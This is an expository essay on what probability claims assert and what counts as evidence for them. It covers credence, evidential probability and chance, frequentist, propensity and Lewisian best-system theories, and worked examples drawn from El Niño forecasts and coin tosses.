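# Probability claims as factual claims: what they assert and what evidence supports them

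## What a stated probability claims

A probability claim gives an event or a proposition a probability, either as a number, as in "there's a 30% chance of rain tomorrow", or in words, as in "the coin is just as likely to land heads as tails". Both examples come from the opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), an article on what makes such statements true or false. Philosophers still disagree about what these claims describe. The 30% might describe a feature of the atmosphere, how strongly the available measurements support rain, or how confident the forecaster feels.

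The disagreement is as old as the modern concept of probability. Suárez, in *Philosophy of Probability and Statistical Modelling*, follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in dating that concept to about 1660. Until then, a "probable" opinion was mainly one that a respected authority vouched for. Afterwards, the word meant both a degree of belief and a tendency in things themselves to turn out one way or another.

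### The parts of a forecast

A forecast of the form "there is a 30% chance of X by date Y" has four parts: an event, a deadline, a number, and the evidence or model behind the number. Forecasters often don't state the evidence.

The October issue of the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the US National Weather Service, includes a forecast of the strength of El Niño, a recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. The forecasters gave a 70% chance that a sea-temperature index would be +2.5°C or more for November to January, and therefore a 30% chance that it would be lower. The index measures how far the surface temperature of one stretch of the Pacific is above normal, relative to the tropics as a whole. In the second claim, the event is an index value below +2.5°C, the deadline is the end of January 2027,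 and the number is 30%. The forecasters based these probabilities on a synthesis of several models from North America and abroad, as they stood in early October.

On 12 November the Climate Prediction Center lowered its probability for the same event and deadline from 70% to about 60%, even though the latest monthly reading for that stretch of ocean had risen from +2.1°C to +2.5°C. The probability depended on model forecasts for the winter as well as on the warming so far.

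Mathematicians write the probability of A given B as P(A | B), and calculate it by dividing the probability that both occur by the probability of B. A fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing on 1. Given that it lands on an odd number, the probability is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Modern textbooks often treat such "conditional" probabilities as a special kind. But in *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, Shafer and Vovk (2003) point out that earlier writers thought every probability belonged to a particular situation, and used a phrase such as "when A is known" only to identify which one. On that older view, a probability of 30% is incomplete if the evidence for it isn't stated.

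### Why one outcome rarely refutes a forecast

If the index stays below +2.5°C, that will not contradict the October forecasters, who gave that outcome a 30% probability. A value of +2.5°C or higher would not prove them right either.

A single outcome is still evidence about a stated probability, but it is weak. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and a rival gives it 60%. If the event occurs, the outcome favours the rival's forecast by two to one, because the rival gave twice the probability to what happened. The evidence accumulates over many forecasts. If ten unrelated events each had a 30% chance, the probability that all ten would occur would be 0.3^10, or about six in a million, so someone who saw all ten occur would have good reason to reject the 30% figure. Checks of this sort on a forecaster's whole record are called calibration.

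A single outcome can show that a forecaster was wrong to call an event impossible or certain. Many probabilists have extended this to very unlikely events. They hold that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen, a rule now known as Cournot's principle. According to *Cournot's principle for measure-theoretic probability* (2024), Jacob Bernoulli first formulated the principle in 1713, and Augustin Cournot seems to have been the first to state, in 1843, that all the predictive power of classical probability comes from it.

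For example, in 10,000 independent tosses of a fair coin, the probability of getting fewer than 4,800 or more than 5,200 heads is about 0.00006. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon counted a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as moral certainty. By that standard, a count outside the range will not occur, and if it does, we must reject the claim that the tosses were fair and independent. The event must be named in advance because every exact sequence of 10,000 heads and tails is far less probable than such a count, and one of them must occur. Shafer and Vovk recount that French and Russian mathematicians supported the principle in the early twentieth century, while German ones disputed it.

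### The axioms, and how much satisfies them

The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published the standard axioms of probability in 1933. An urn of 100 marbles, of which 30 are red, 50 blue and 20 green, illustrates the basic three:

- No probability is less than zero. No group of marbles makes up a negative share of the urn.
- The probability that something or other on the full list of possibilities occurs is 1. All the marbles together make up the whole urn.
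- If two outcomes cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities. Red marbles are 0.3 of the urn and blue ones 0.5, so marbles that are red or blue are 0.8 of it.

In symbols, P(A) ≥ 0; P(Ω) = 1, where Ω is the full set of possibilities; and P(A ∪ B) = P(A) + P(B) when A and B do not overlap. For marbles, the addition rule is simple arithmetic, (30 + 50)/100. Abraham De Moivre derived the rule by counting cases this way in the early eighteenth century.

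A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences can obey the same axioms, and philosophers call them coherent when they do. Someone watching a three-horse race might have a credence of 0.3 that the first horse will win, 0.5 for the second and 0.2 for the third, and 0.8 that the winner will be one of the first two. These numbers are the same as those for the urn, although they don't come from counting.

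People's credences can also break the axioms, but there are practical reasons to avoid this. A forecaster might give 0.3 to rain and 0.8 to no rain, which adds up to 1.1. The Brier score, a common penalty, sums the squared gaps between each forecast and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that does not. This forecaster's penalty is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13 if it rains and 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13 if it stays dry. A colleague who gives 0.25 and 0.75 gets a lower penalty in both cases, 1.125 if it rains and 0.125 if it stays dry. Recht (2026), in *Matters of Degree*, lecture notes for a graduate course on forecasting, gives this as a strategic reason for coherence and mentions a parallel argument about betting with bookmakers.

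Proportions and coherent credences both obey the axioms, so the axioms cannot be used to decide which of them a probability is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that mass, length, area and volume also obey the axioms once rescaled so that the total is 1, as does the trivial rule that gives 1 to every true sentence and 0 to every false one. The axioms also do not supply starting values for anything between certainty and impossibility. If red has probability 0.3 and blue 0.5, the axioms give 0.8 for red or blue, but the 0.3 and the 0.5 have to come from elsewhere.

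The philosopher Rudolf Carnap separated two kinds of probability for this reason. In Recht's restatement, Probability 1 is the credence that a hypothesis deserves in the light of the facts, or that a person actually has in it, and Probability 2 is the relative frequency of a property in a set of objects, real or hypothetical. Recht adds a Probability 0 for the pure mathematics, which covers any list of non-negative numbers that sums to one. He also observes that anyone can check the axioms on marbles but not on beliefs. He is right that no such check shows why beliefs should obey the axioms, but anyone can add up the credences that a person states, as with the 0.3 and 0.8 above. A more serious difficulty is that Probability 1 combines the credence that the evidence warrants with the credence that a person has, and these are the same only when the person has judged the evidence correctly.

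### What makes a claim factual

From here on, a "factual" claim means one that meets three conditions. People who call a probability "a fact" or "just an opinion" tend not to distinguish these conditions.

A factual claim must have a truth condition, which is what would have to be the case for the claim to be true. "Thirty of the marbles are red" has a truth condition, but a cheer for the red marbles does not.

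The truth condition must also be independent of the speaker's opinion. "I am 30% confident that it will rain" is true or false depending on the speaker's state of mind. If a colleague replies "I am 60% confident", both statements can be true, so the two speakers have not yet contradicted each other, whereas two people who give different counts for the same urn have.

Finally, there must be some possible observation or argument that would give a reason to accept or reject the claim. A claim can meet the other conditions and still fail this one. For example, if an urn burned centuries ago and no one recorded its contents, the claim that it held an even number of marbles is either true or false, but there may be no evidence left to show which.

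"Factual" describes the kind of claim someone has made. A factual claim can still be false, or made without good grounds. In the same urn, 30% of the marbles are red. A person who announces that half are red has made a factual claim that is false. A person who guesses 30% without looking has made one that is true but has no support. A person who draws ten marbles, replacing each before the next draw, and happens to get five reds has some support for a figure of one half, even though that figure is wrong.

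### Three readings of a probability claim

Ordinary language partly distinguishes a probability in the world from one that reflects a state of knowledge. Suárez contrasts "it is possible that my child rode his bicycle", which reflects what the speaker does not know, with "it is possible for my child to ride his bicycle", which describes what the child can do. The word "probable" does not allow this switch from "that" to "for", so the same probability sentence has three main readings, each with a different truth condition.

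| Reading | What would make "there is a 30% chance of X by date Y" true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The world gives X a probability of 0.3, whatever anyone believes | A radium atom will probably decay within 10,000 years |
| Evidential probability | The body of evidence in question supports X to degree 0.3, whatever anyone believes | Given the geological data, California will probably have a major earthquake this decade |
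| Credence | The speaker's confidence in X is 0.3 | I'm fairly confident, though not certain, of rain in Canberra this week |

The examples follow those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which also warns that the boundaries between these concepts are not firm. Some philosophers reject one of the concepts as unintelligible, and others try to reduce all of them to one. The entry for credence treats the sentence as a report about the speaker. On another view, the speaker expresses confidence without reporting it, much as a groan expresses pain, and the sentence then has no truth condition. Bruno de Finetti, the best-known defender of probability as personal belief, denied that probabilities exist outside people's minds.

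Whether the two El Niño bulletins disagree depends on how their probabilities are read. If October's 30% and November's 40% are evidential probabilities, both can be true, because each is relative to a different body of evidence. If they report credences, the forecasters changed their minds. If they are chances, either the chance changed between October and November or at least one figure was wrong.

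### Le Cam's three questions

The statistician Lucien Le Cam devised three examples that challenge the readings. In *A Note on Metastatistics*, Le Cam (1977) argued against the "neo-Bayesian" school, which treats every probability as a degree of belief. He gave three reasons people can be uncertain. They may lack information, as with the probability that Eudoxus had bigger feet than Euclid. The outcome may depend on something like a roulette wheel, as with the probability that a toss of a fair coin will land tails. Or they could find the answer by pure logic but the work is too hard, as with the probability that digit number 10<sup>137</sup> + 1 of π is a 7.

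Eudoxus and Euclid were Greek mathematicians who died more than two thousand years ago. Either Eudoxus had bigger feet than Euclid or he did not, so if chance applies to the matter at all, the chance that he did is now 0 or 1. An answer of one half makes sense only as a credence or as a judgement about evidence, on the ground that nothing known favours either man. Whether a lack of evidence can justify exactly one half is disputed. The claim that Eudoxus had bigger feet is about the men's feet, and it has a truth condition even if no evidence survives. "The probability is one half" is a further claim, and its truth condition depends on how "probability" is read.

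A fair coin has a one-half probability of heads by definition, but the probability for a real coin is an empirical matter. Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, notes that someone who knew a coin's exact mass distribution and initial velocities could predict the toss with certainty. Modeling the toss as random is, in a phrase he takes from Freedman and Berk, an empirical commitment, because the model implies predictions that later tosses can contradict. Real tosses do seem to differ slightly from the simple model of even chances, since Stark cites an estimate that a coin lands with the same side up as it started about 51% of the time. Over 40,000 tosses, that would mean 20,400 same-side landings where the simple model predicts 20,000, a gap of four standard deviations, which is too large to attribute to chance. A person who sees tails facing up before the toss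 therefore has evidence that the probability of tails is near 0.51, while a person who does not see the coin has no reason to move from 0.50.

The digit of π is the hardest case for all the readings. The definition of π fixes the digit, so no chance is involved, though most people would put the probability at one in ten. Every mathematician already has the evidence needed to settle the question, so if evidential probability takes account of everything the evidence implies, it must also be 0 or 1. The credence reading works better, since a person can be 10% confident, but a perfectly coherent reasoner who had worked out all the consequences of arithmetic would not be. Le Cam remarked that even de Finetti and Leonard Savage, the leading figures of the school he was attacking, admitted that personal probabilities in such cases are fleeting, because the effort of working one out can remove the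 uncertainty it was meant to measure.

Le Cam's general complaint was that a probability of one half does not show how anyone arrived at it. The speaker may not have thought about the question, may have no information, or may know that a fair coin toss will decide it. A believer in personal probability can answer by publishing the evidence along with the number. Le Cam thought that anyone who gave this answer conceded his point, by admitting that the probability alone leaves out relevant information. He was right that a single number leaves this out, which is a strong reason to count the evidence as part of a probability claim, but it does not follow that the number is meaningless.

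### Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty

Risk analysts have standard terms for much of what Le Cam was describing. Aleatory uncertainty comes from a random process, such as a lottery draw or radioactive decay. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance of something that people could in principle learn. These terms classify sources of uncertainty, whereas the three readings are about what makes a claim true. Even so, chance fits aleatory uncertainty most naturally, and either a credence or an evidential probability can describe epistemic uncertainty. Euclid's feet and the digit of π are both cases of epistemic uncertainty, although finding the digit takes calculation rather than further observation.

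Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty can be present at once. Stark's example is a bent coin whose chance of heads nobody knows. Uncertainty about that chance is epistemic, and a long series of tosses would reduce it. Someone who learned the chance exactly would still not know how the next toss would land, and that uncertainty is aleatory.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7, and a person has a credence of one half in each. The person's probability for heads on the next toss is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin. Their probability for two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin. As Le Cam complained, the probability for one toss hides the person's ignorance of the coin's chance of heads, but the probability for two tosses reveals some of it.

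Stark objects that the calculation multiplies a credence by a chance as though they were measurements of the same kind. He compares this to treating a guess at an object's weight as equally good as a reading from a scale. The comparison is fair in one respect, because tosses can test the 0.3 and the 0.7, while the equal split between them came from having no information. A second person who started with a credence of 0.9 that the chance is 0.3 would get 0.34 for heads on the next toss. Before anyone has tossed the coin, neither the axioms nor any data favour 0.34 over the 0.5 that the equal split gives, or the reverse.

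## Probability as a fact about the world

If a bent coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7 and nobody knows which, then one of those figures is right, whatever people think. Philosophers who accept such chances disagree about what makes a figure right. Some say the chance is how often the coin lands heads, and others say it is a tendency of the coin and the way people toss it. The American philosopher David Lewis eventually argued that chances are the probabilities given by the best overall summary of everything that happens in the universe.

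### Actual frequencies

The English logician John Venn, writing in 1876 about the proportion of boys and girls among births, held that probability is nothing more than that proportion. On this theory, known as finite frequentism, "the chance of heads is 0.3" is true if 30% of the actual tosses in some class land heads. The evidence for the claim is a count of those tosses, which settles the question if it is complete and supports an estimate if it is partial.

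Finite frequentism makes chances easy to check, but it also means that a coin's chance of heads can never differ from its actual frequency of heads. If a fair coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses and is never tossed again, its chance of heads is 0.9. If a coin is tossed only once, its chance of heads is 0 or 1, and if it is never tossed, its chance is undefined. No coin with an odd number of tosses can be fair. The problem remains even with a million tosses, since a fair coin has only about a 1 in 1,250 chance of landing heads exactly 500,000 times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which sets out most of these cases, notes that the problem is worst for events that cannot recur, such as the 2020 US presidential election.

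Finite frequentism also produces probabilities where there seem to be none. The Encyclopedia's author, the Eiffel Tower, a sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach and Mount Everest form a class of four. Two are less than seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that the author has a one-half probability of being less than seven feet tall. A frequentist can reply that only some classes count, but then faces the reference class problem of finding a rule for choosing them.

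### Limits of endless sequences

Two twentieth-century frequentists, the mathematician Richard von Mises and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, replaced the actual count with a limit. On their view, the probability of heads is the value that the share of heads approaches as a coin is tossed forever. If the tosses begin H, T, H, H, H, T, the shares are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 4/6. The shares approach a value if they eventually stay within any chosen margin of it, however small. "The chance of heads is 0.3" is then true if an endless series of such tosses would have a limiting frequency of 0.3. A fair coin that lands heads nine times in ten tosses no longer counts as biased, because ten tosses have no effect on the limit.

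Von Mises called an endless sequence of tosses a collective if the relative frequency of heads approaches a limit and that limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence selected by a rule. The rule may use only a toss's position and the results of earlier tosses. The alternating sequence H, T, H, T, ... has a limit of 1/2 but is not a collective, because a gambler who bet only on the odd-numbered tosses would see heads every time.

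No finite run of tosses determines the limiting frequency of heads. Suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in its first 1,000 tosses. If 30% of the next 999,000 tosses land heads, the overall share falls to 300,300 in a million, or 0.3003, and it moves still closer to 0.3 if later tosses continue at that rate. The first 1,000 tosses are compatible with a limit of 0.3, 0.6 or any other value, or with no limit. Reichenbach responded with a rule of induction: after m heads in n tosses, infer that the limit is m/n. If there is a limit, the estimates of someone who keeps applying the rule will eventually stay close to it, but that person won't know when this has happened.

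No finite set of measurements can prove a claim about a limit, but the same is true of a law of nature. The more serious objection is that there may be no fact about what the limit would be. Lewis argued in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980) that there is no single sequence that would result from tossing a coin forever. Countless sequences might result, including one that is heads every time. The limit can also depend on the order of the tosses. For example, the proportion of even numbers among the whole numbers approaches one half in the usual order, but one quarter if the numbers are arranged as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on. Tosses have a natural order in time, but if people made them on a train that shuttled back and forth, ordering them from west to east might give a different limit.

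Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, tries to answer these objections by starting from physics instead of from observed sequences. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the initial state of the universe fixes the result of every toss. Hubert calls a frequency typical if it occurs, at least approximately, for almost all possible initial states, and identifies probabilities with typical long-run frequencies. A claim about such a frequency is a prediction of a physical theory, so evidence for the theory also supports the claim. Hubert concedes that people can rarely derive the prediction in practice, and may have to rely on past observations or symmetry instead. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to know the chance of rain, but the account does supply the fact that von Mises's definition seemed to lack.

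Neither version gives a probability to a single event. Von Mises held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning for one person. He also rejected the probability of winning a battle, and compared it to using the physicist's concept of work to calculate the "work" an actor does in reciting a part. Hubert agrees that a scientific concept can be narrower than the everyday one. But a collective is infinite, so by von Mises's standard "probability of death" has no meaning for a million people either. Reichenbach allowed people to transfer a sequence's probability to one of its members, but called the resulting meaning "fictitious".

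### Propensities

The philosopher Karl Popper wanted probabilities for single events because quantum mechanics seemed to require them. Physicists give a radium atom a probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years, and the number appears to describe that atom. In 1957 Popper proposed that probabilities are propensities, which are tendencies of a physical set-up to produce outcomes. For a coin toss, the set-up includes the tossing device and the surroundings as well as the coin.

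Popper first used "propensity" to mean a tendency to produce a certain frequency over many repetitions. In this sense, a fair die has a very strong tendency to land three about one-sixth of the time. He later applied propensities to particular situations, so that the die has a weak tendency, of strength 1/6, to land three on the next throw. Only the later version gives a direct truth condition for a claim about one event. "There is a 30% chance of heads" is true if this set-up has a tendency of strength 0.3 to produce heads. Evidence for this claim can come from repeating the set-up or from studying its physical features.

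The British philosopher D. H. Mellor defended a theory of this kind. His *Possibility, chance and necessity* (2000) treats chances as measures of degrees of possibility. On this view, saying that the horse Pink Gin has some chance of winning the Derby means that he can win, while saying he has no chance means that, as a matter of fact, he can't.

Critics charge that calling a probability a "propensity" labels it without explaining it. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to put people to sleep. "The coin often lands heads because it has a strong propensity to land heads" seems just as empty. *Review of D. H. Mellor, The Matter of Chance* (Glynn 2011) summarises the reply Mellor gave in his 1971 book, that a disposition can explain an event if there is independent evidence for the disposition. Laws connect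 fragility to molecular structure, so fragility can explain why a glass broke. Laws likewise connect a coin's bias to its centre of gravity.

Mellor used this connection to derive a chance of 1/2 without counting any tosses. His coin is symmetrical in every respect relevant to bias and cannot land on its edge. Chalking a T on the heads side and an H on the tails side makes no difference to how it lands. The tails side, now marked H, has every relevant property that the heads side has, so its chance of landing up must equal the original chance of heads. Heads and tails therefore have equal chances, and each is 1/2.

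Glynn objects that the argument requires only that chances depend on physical properties, and that if a law relates a coin's centre of gravity directly to its chance of heads, a propensity adds nothing. This is a good objection to propensities as an extra layer of explanation, but it does not show that a set-up lacks a chance of its own, which is the part of Popper's proposal that matters for single events.

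### Humphreys's problem

The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a separate difficulty in 1985, about the conditional probability of an earlier event given a later one. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 have an illness, and that a test comes out positive for 90 of them and for 495 of the 9,900 healthy people. The probability that someone with a positive result is ill is 90/585, or about 15%. That figure is a frequency and a sensible credence, but it is hard to see how it could be a propensity. An ill person may have a tendency to test positive, but a positive result has no tendency to have come from an ill person, because the illness came first.

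Humphreys restates a formal version of the argument in *Some Considerations on Conditional Chances*. A source emits photons towards a half-silvered mirror, which transmits some and reflects others. Suppose a photon has a 0.5 probability of reaching the mirror and, if it does, a 0.5 probability of passing through. A photon can't pass through without reaching the mirror, so by the ordinary rules the probability that it reached the mirror, given that it passed through, is 0.25/0.25 = 1. But the photon passes through after it reaches the mirror, so passing through can't influence whether it gets there. If conditional propensities measure causal influence, the propensity to reach the mirror should remain 0.5 whether or not the photon later passes through. The two answers conflict, so propensities of this kind don't obey the standard axioms.

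One reply is to deny that every conditional probability measures influence. Schwarz (2011) argues in *Conditional probabilities and Humphreys' Paradox* that each set-up has its own probabilities for its outcomes, and that conditional probabilities within a set-up are just ratios of these. When someone throws a die, the probability of a two given an even number is 1/3, but nobody thinks that landing on an even number causes the die to land on two. Another reply, from Suárez's *Propensities and pragmatism*, is to stop identifying propensities with probabilities. Both replies remove the contradiction, but they also mean that a propensity theorist can no longer explain every probability simply by calling it a tendency.

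### How chance should guide credence

Whatever chances are, people who know them should use them. Lewis stated the connection as the Principal Principle:

Cr(A | chance of A is x, and E) = x, for admissible E.

Here Cr is a reasonable person's credence before the evidence comes in, and E is any further evidence. Evidence is admissible if it affects credence in A only by affecting credence about A's chance. Lewis counted nearly all information about the past as admissible, along with information about how chances depend on what has happened.

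Suppose Ana is certain that a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of heads on the next toss. Her credence in heads should be 0.7. She then learns that the last ten tosses all landed tails. If she remains certain that the chance is 0.7, her credence should remain 0.7, because past tosses are evidence about the next one only insofar as they are evidence about its chance. Ten tails would be a good reason to doubt that the chance is 0.7. Lewis considered a similar case, in which someone stays sure that a coin is fair after it lands heads 86 times in 100. He pointed out that even if this certainty is unreasonable, there can be a sensible answer to what the person should believe about the next toss.

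Evidence about the result itself is inadmissible. Suppose someone tosses Ana's coin out of her sight, and a witness who reports correctly 90% of the time, whichever way a coin lands, tells her it landed tails. The probability that the coin lands heads and the witness wrongly reports tails is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that it lands tails and the witness correctly reports tails is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Ana's credence in heads should now be 0.07/(0.07 + 0.27), or about 0.21, even though she still knows that the chance of heads just before the toss was 0.7.

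People who don't know the chance should average over the possibilities. In Lewis's example, someone has a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Their credence in heads should be 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

The principle also explains how tosses can be evidence about a chance. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 0.3 or 0.7. One person divides their credence equally between the two, while another has a credence of 0.9 that the chance is 0.3. Seven heads in ten tosses is about 30 times as probable if the chance is 0.7, and the Principal Principle requires both people to use this ratio. After seeing that result, the first person's credence in 0.7 rises from 0.5 to 0.97, and the second's from 0.1 to 0.77. If the next ten tosses also include seven heads, both credences rise to about 0.99 or higher. The starting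 credences therefore soon make little difference, although they still have no support from data.

In Lewis's account, chances change with time. In his example, a walker enters a labyrinth at 11:00, choosing each turn by tossing a coin, and has a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 some bad turns have cut the chance to 26%. By 11:45 better luck has raised it to 78%, and at 11:49 the walker arrives and the chance becomes 100% and stays there. Two forecasts made at different times can therefore give different chances for the same event and both be right. Once the event has happened or failed to happen, its chance is either 100% or 0%.

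### Chances as the best summary of events

In 1980 Lewis left open what chances are. He hoped that all facts about the world, including facts about chance, would depend on what happens at particular times and places. Philosophers call this view Humean, after David Hume. Propensities don't fit it, because two universes could contain the same events and still differ in their propensities. In 1994 Lewis proposed the best-system account, a theory of chance that does fit.

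Lewis defined chance in terms of the best summary of the history of the universe, meaning the one that best balances simplicity and information. A list of every event would be too complex, and "something happens" would give too little information. Summaries that include probabilities are also judged on fit, which is how probable they make the events that actually occur. Lewis took the laws of nature to be the general statements in the best summary, and chances to be the probabilities it assigns. "This atom has a 30% chance of decaying by Friday" is then true if 30% is the figure that follows from that summary.

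Loewer (2004), in *David Lewis's Humean Theory of Objective Chance*, considers a universe consisting only of 1,000 coin flips. Suppose that 503 land heads, in no particular order. The summary "each flip has a 0.5 chance of heads" makes the actual sequence about 10<sup>39</sup> times as probable as "each flip has a 0.3 chance" does. A figure of 0.503 would fit best, but only about 2% better than 0.5, which is too small a gain to justify the extra digits. Under Lewis's account, the chance is therefore 0.5 although the frequency is 0.503, so the account is not finite frequentism. It can also assign a chance to an atom that is the only one of its kind, provided a simple law covers that atom along with many others.

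Nobody can survey the whole history of the universe, so scientists assess best-system chances using the same kind of evidence they use for theories in general. They look at observed frequencies and whether a simple theory accounts for them across many kinds of cases.

Loewer also argues that Lewis's account explains why chances should guide credence, while propensity accounts leave this mysterious. A probability of 0.9 for rain is informative only to someone who lets it affect their confidence. A summary counts as the best partly because it gives high probabilities to what happens, so someone who accepts it as the best but adopts other credences is ignoring what they take to be the best source. Loewer adds that people could instead use a reversed rule, with a credence of 0.1 wherever the summary gives 0.9, but they would then choose a summary with the probabilities reversed and end up with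 the same credences.

Lewis's critics have asked how simplicity should be judged. Someone could abbreviate an enormous theory as "T" and call it the simplest of all. Lewis replied that the competing theories must be written in a language whose basic terms pick out natural properties, such as mass and charge, but some philosophers deny that any properties are special in this way. He also worried that the balance between simplicity and information might depend on human psychology, but thought that if we are lucky, one theory will be best by any reasonable standard.

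A harder objection is that the same events seem compatible with different chances. A coin with a 0.52 chance of heads could easily land heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. If those tosses were the whole of history, the best summary of them would put the chance at 0.5. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* (Ismael 2011) argues that this counts against defining chances in terms of events. It also argues that if chances were entirely separate from events, a coin could land heads today and still have a chance tomorrow of having landed tails today, which nobody can make sense of. Loewer accepts that the best-system account conflicts with the intuition about the 0.52 coin, but thinks we should give up the intuition, because nobody would have a reason to follow a chance that was independent of all events.

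### Undermining

Lewis's account has a technical fault that he called a "big bad bug". Suppose about half of the 1,000 flips in Loewer's universe land heads, so that the best summary gives each flip a chance of 1/2, and 250 of the first 500 land heads. The chance that all the remaining flips will land heads is then (1/2)<sup>500</sup>, or about 3 × 10<sup>−151</sup>, which is greater than zero. But if that happened, history would contain 750 heads, including an unbroken run of 500, and the best summary would no longer give every flip a chance of 1/2, so the theory gives a chance to an event that would undermine it.

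This leads to a contradiction when combined with the Principal Principle. Suppose someone is certain that the true chance of heads is 1/2 on every flip and that there are only 1,000 flips. Their credence in 500 more heads should be 3 × 10<sup>−151</sup>, according to the principle. But on the best-system account, that future is logically incompatible with what they are certain of, so their credence should be zero.

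Lewis saw the difficulty in 1980 and took it to rule out this kind of theory. He later changed the principle instead, adopting a repair from the philosopher Ned Hall. The new rule is Cr(A | T) = chance of A given T, where T is the complete theory of chance. The chance of 500 more heads, given that T is true, is zero, which matches the credence.

To see how the rules differ, suppose a universe contains only four flips, and the theory that gives heads a chance of 1/2 is best only if exactly two of them land heads. The chance that the first two both land heads is 1/4, so the old rule sets the credence at 1/4. Only one of the six sequences with exactly two heads begins with two heads, so the chance given the theory is 1/6, and the new rule sets the credence at 1/6. With exactly 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the corresponding credences are 0.25 and 0.24975.

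Lewis was content with chances that satisfy the original principle almost perfectly. Vranas, in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?*, argues that the original principle might not conflict with Lewis's Humean view, while Finn (2014), in *Humean Supervenience Rebugged*, argues that the repair fails. Propensity theorists don't face this problem because a propensity of 1/2 is compatible with any sequence of heads and tails. Undermining is a much bigger problem for Lewis's definition of chance than for the use of chances in practice, because the correction is far too small to affect any forecast in a universe with as many events as ours.

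### Chance under deterministic laws

Laws are deterministic if the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws, fixes everything that happens later. Lewis held that under such laws every chance is 0 or 1, and his own principle supports this. Suppose a coin about to be tossed has a 0.5 chance of heads. The exact state of the coin, the hand and the air is information about the past, so it is admissible, and so are the laws. Someone who knew all this and the chance should therefore have a credence of 0.5 in heads. But under deterministic laws the same information implies how the coin will land, so the credence should be 0 or 1, and the chance cannot have been 0.5.

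Lewis thought that a tossed coin has a chance of landing heads somewhere between 0 and 1, because he doubted that the actual laws of nature are deterministic. Air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds between the coin and the air, and he thought these bonds form and break by chance. He was less sure that anyone could design a toss with a chance of heads known to be exactly 50%, and offered radioactive decay as an example instead for readers who doubted that such a toss was possible.

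Another defence of the coin's 0.5 relies on the mechanics of the toss rather than on quantum events. Physicists can work out which combinations of upward speed and spin make a coin land on the side it started on. On a graph, these combinations form narrow bands that alternate with bands for the opposite result, and the two sets cover about equal areas except at low speeds and spins. A person cannot control a toss finely enough to stay within one band, so almost any smooth spread of speeds and spins gives heads about half the time. Hubert points out that this explanation starts from a probability distribution over the tosses, and so may explain probabilities by assuming them. The reply is that the result barely depends on which distribution one assumes, unless it is an eccentric one.

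Defenders of such chances find their best case in statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat through the motion of particles. Newton's laws allow a broken glass to reassemble itself, but almost none of the possible arrangements of its particles would lead it to do so. Physicists turn "almost none" into a probability by adding a distribution over the possible starting states. Loewer and the philosopher David Albert apply this to the whole universe with three assumptions: deterministic laws, an early state of low entropy (roughly, a highly ordered one), and a probability distribution over the exact states compatible with it. Loewer argues that the distribution belongs in the best summary because it is simple to state and adds an enormous amount of information, and that its probabilities are therefore as objective as any others.

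The older view is that these probabilities are credences that reflect ignorance of the particles. Loewer replies that ignorance cannot explain what happens, because an ice cube melts regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules. That is persuasive about the melting, but a defender of the older view can accept that the physical arrangement explains it and still hold that the probability describes what people should expect.

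Whether quantum events have chances between 0 and 1, by Lewis's strict standard, depends on which quantum theory is true. Loewer explains in *Objective Chance* that in one family of theories, a system's state evolves deterministically except that at any moment it has some chance of collapsing into a narrower state. If one of these theories is true, a decaying atom has an intermediate chance. Bohmian mechanics, a rival theory, combines deterministic laws with a probability distribution over starting positions and yields the predictions of standard quantum mechanics. If it is true, radium decay is deterministic, like a coin toss, and has no intermediate chance. Ismael reports, however, that physicists expect the laws of any successor theory to remain probabilistic.

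To keep chances between 0 and 1 under deterministic laws, a philosopher has to reject a step in the argument from Lewis's principle, most naturally the assumption that the exact starting state is admissible. A chance of 0.5 then guides people who know only the large-scale facts, and anyone who knew the position and speed of every particle would have better information, as Ana did after the witness spoke. This makes chance relative to a level of description, and Lewis's followers can object to that. But whether a given share of the possible starting states leads to heads still doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so such a probability can satisfy the conditions for a factual claim.

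### Forecasts of single events

Suppose a forecaster says that a candidate has a 30% chance of winning next month's election. For a finite frequentist, the probability that the candidate wins this election, taken alone, is 0 or 1, and any other figure has to describe a class of elections. For von Mises, the forecaster's claim is meaningless. A frequentist can accept a forecast that candidates with similar polling win 30% of the time, but that claim has a different truth condition.

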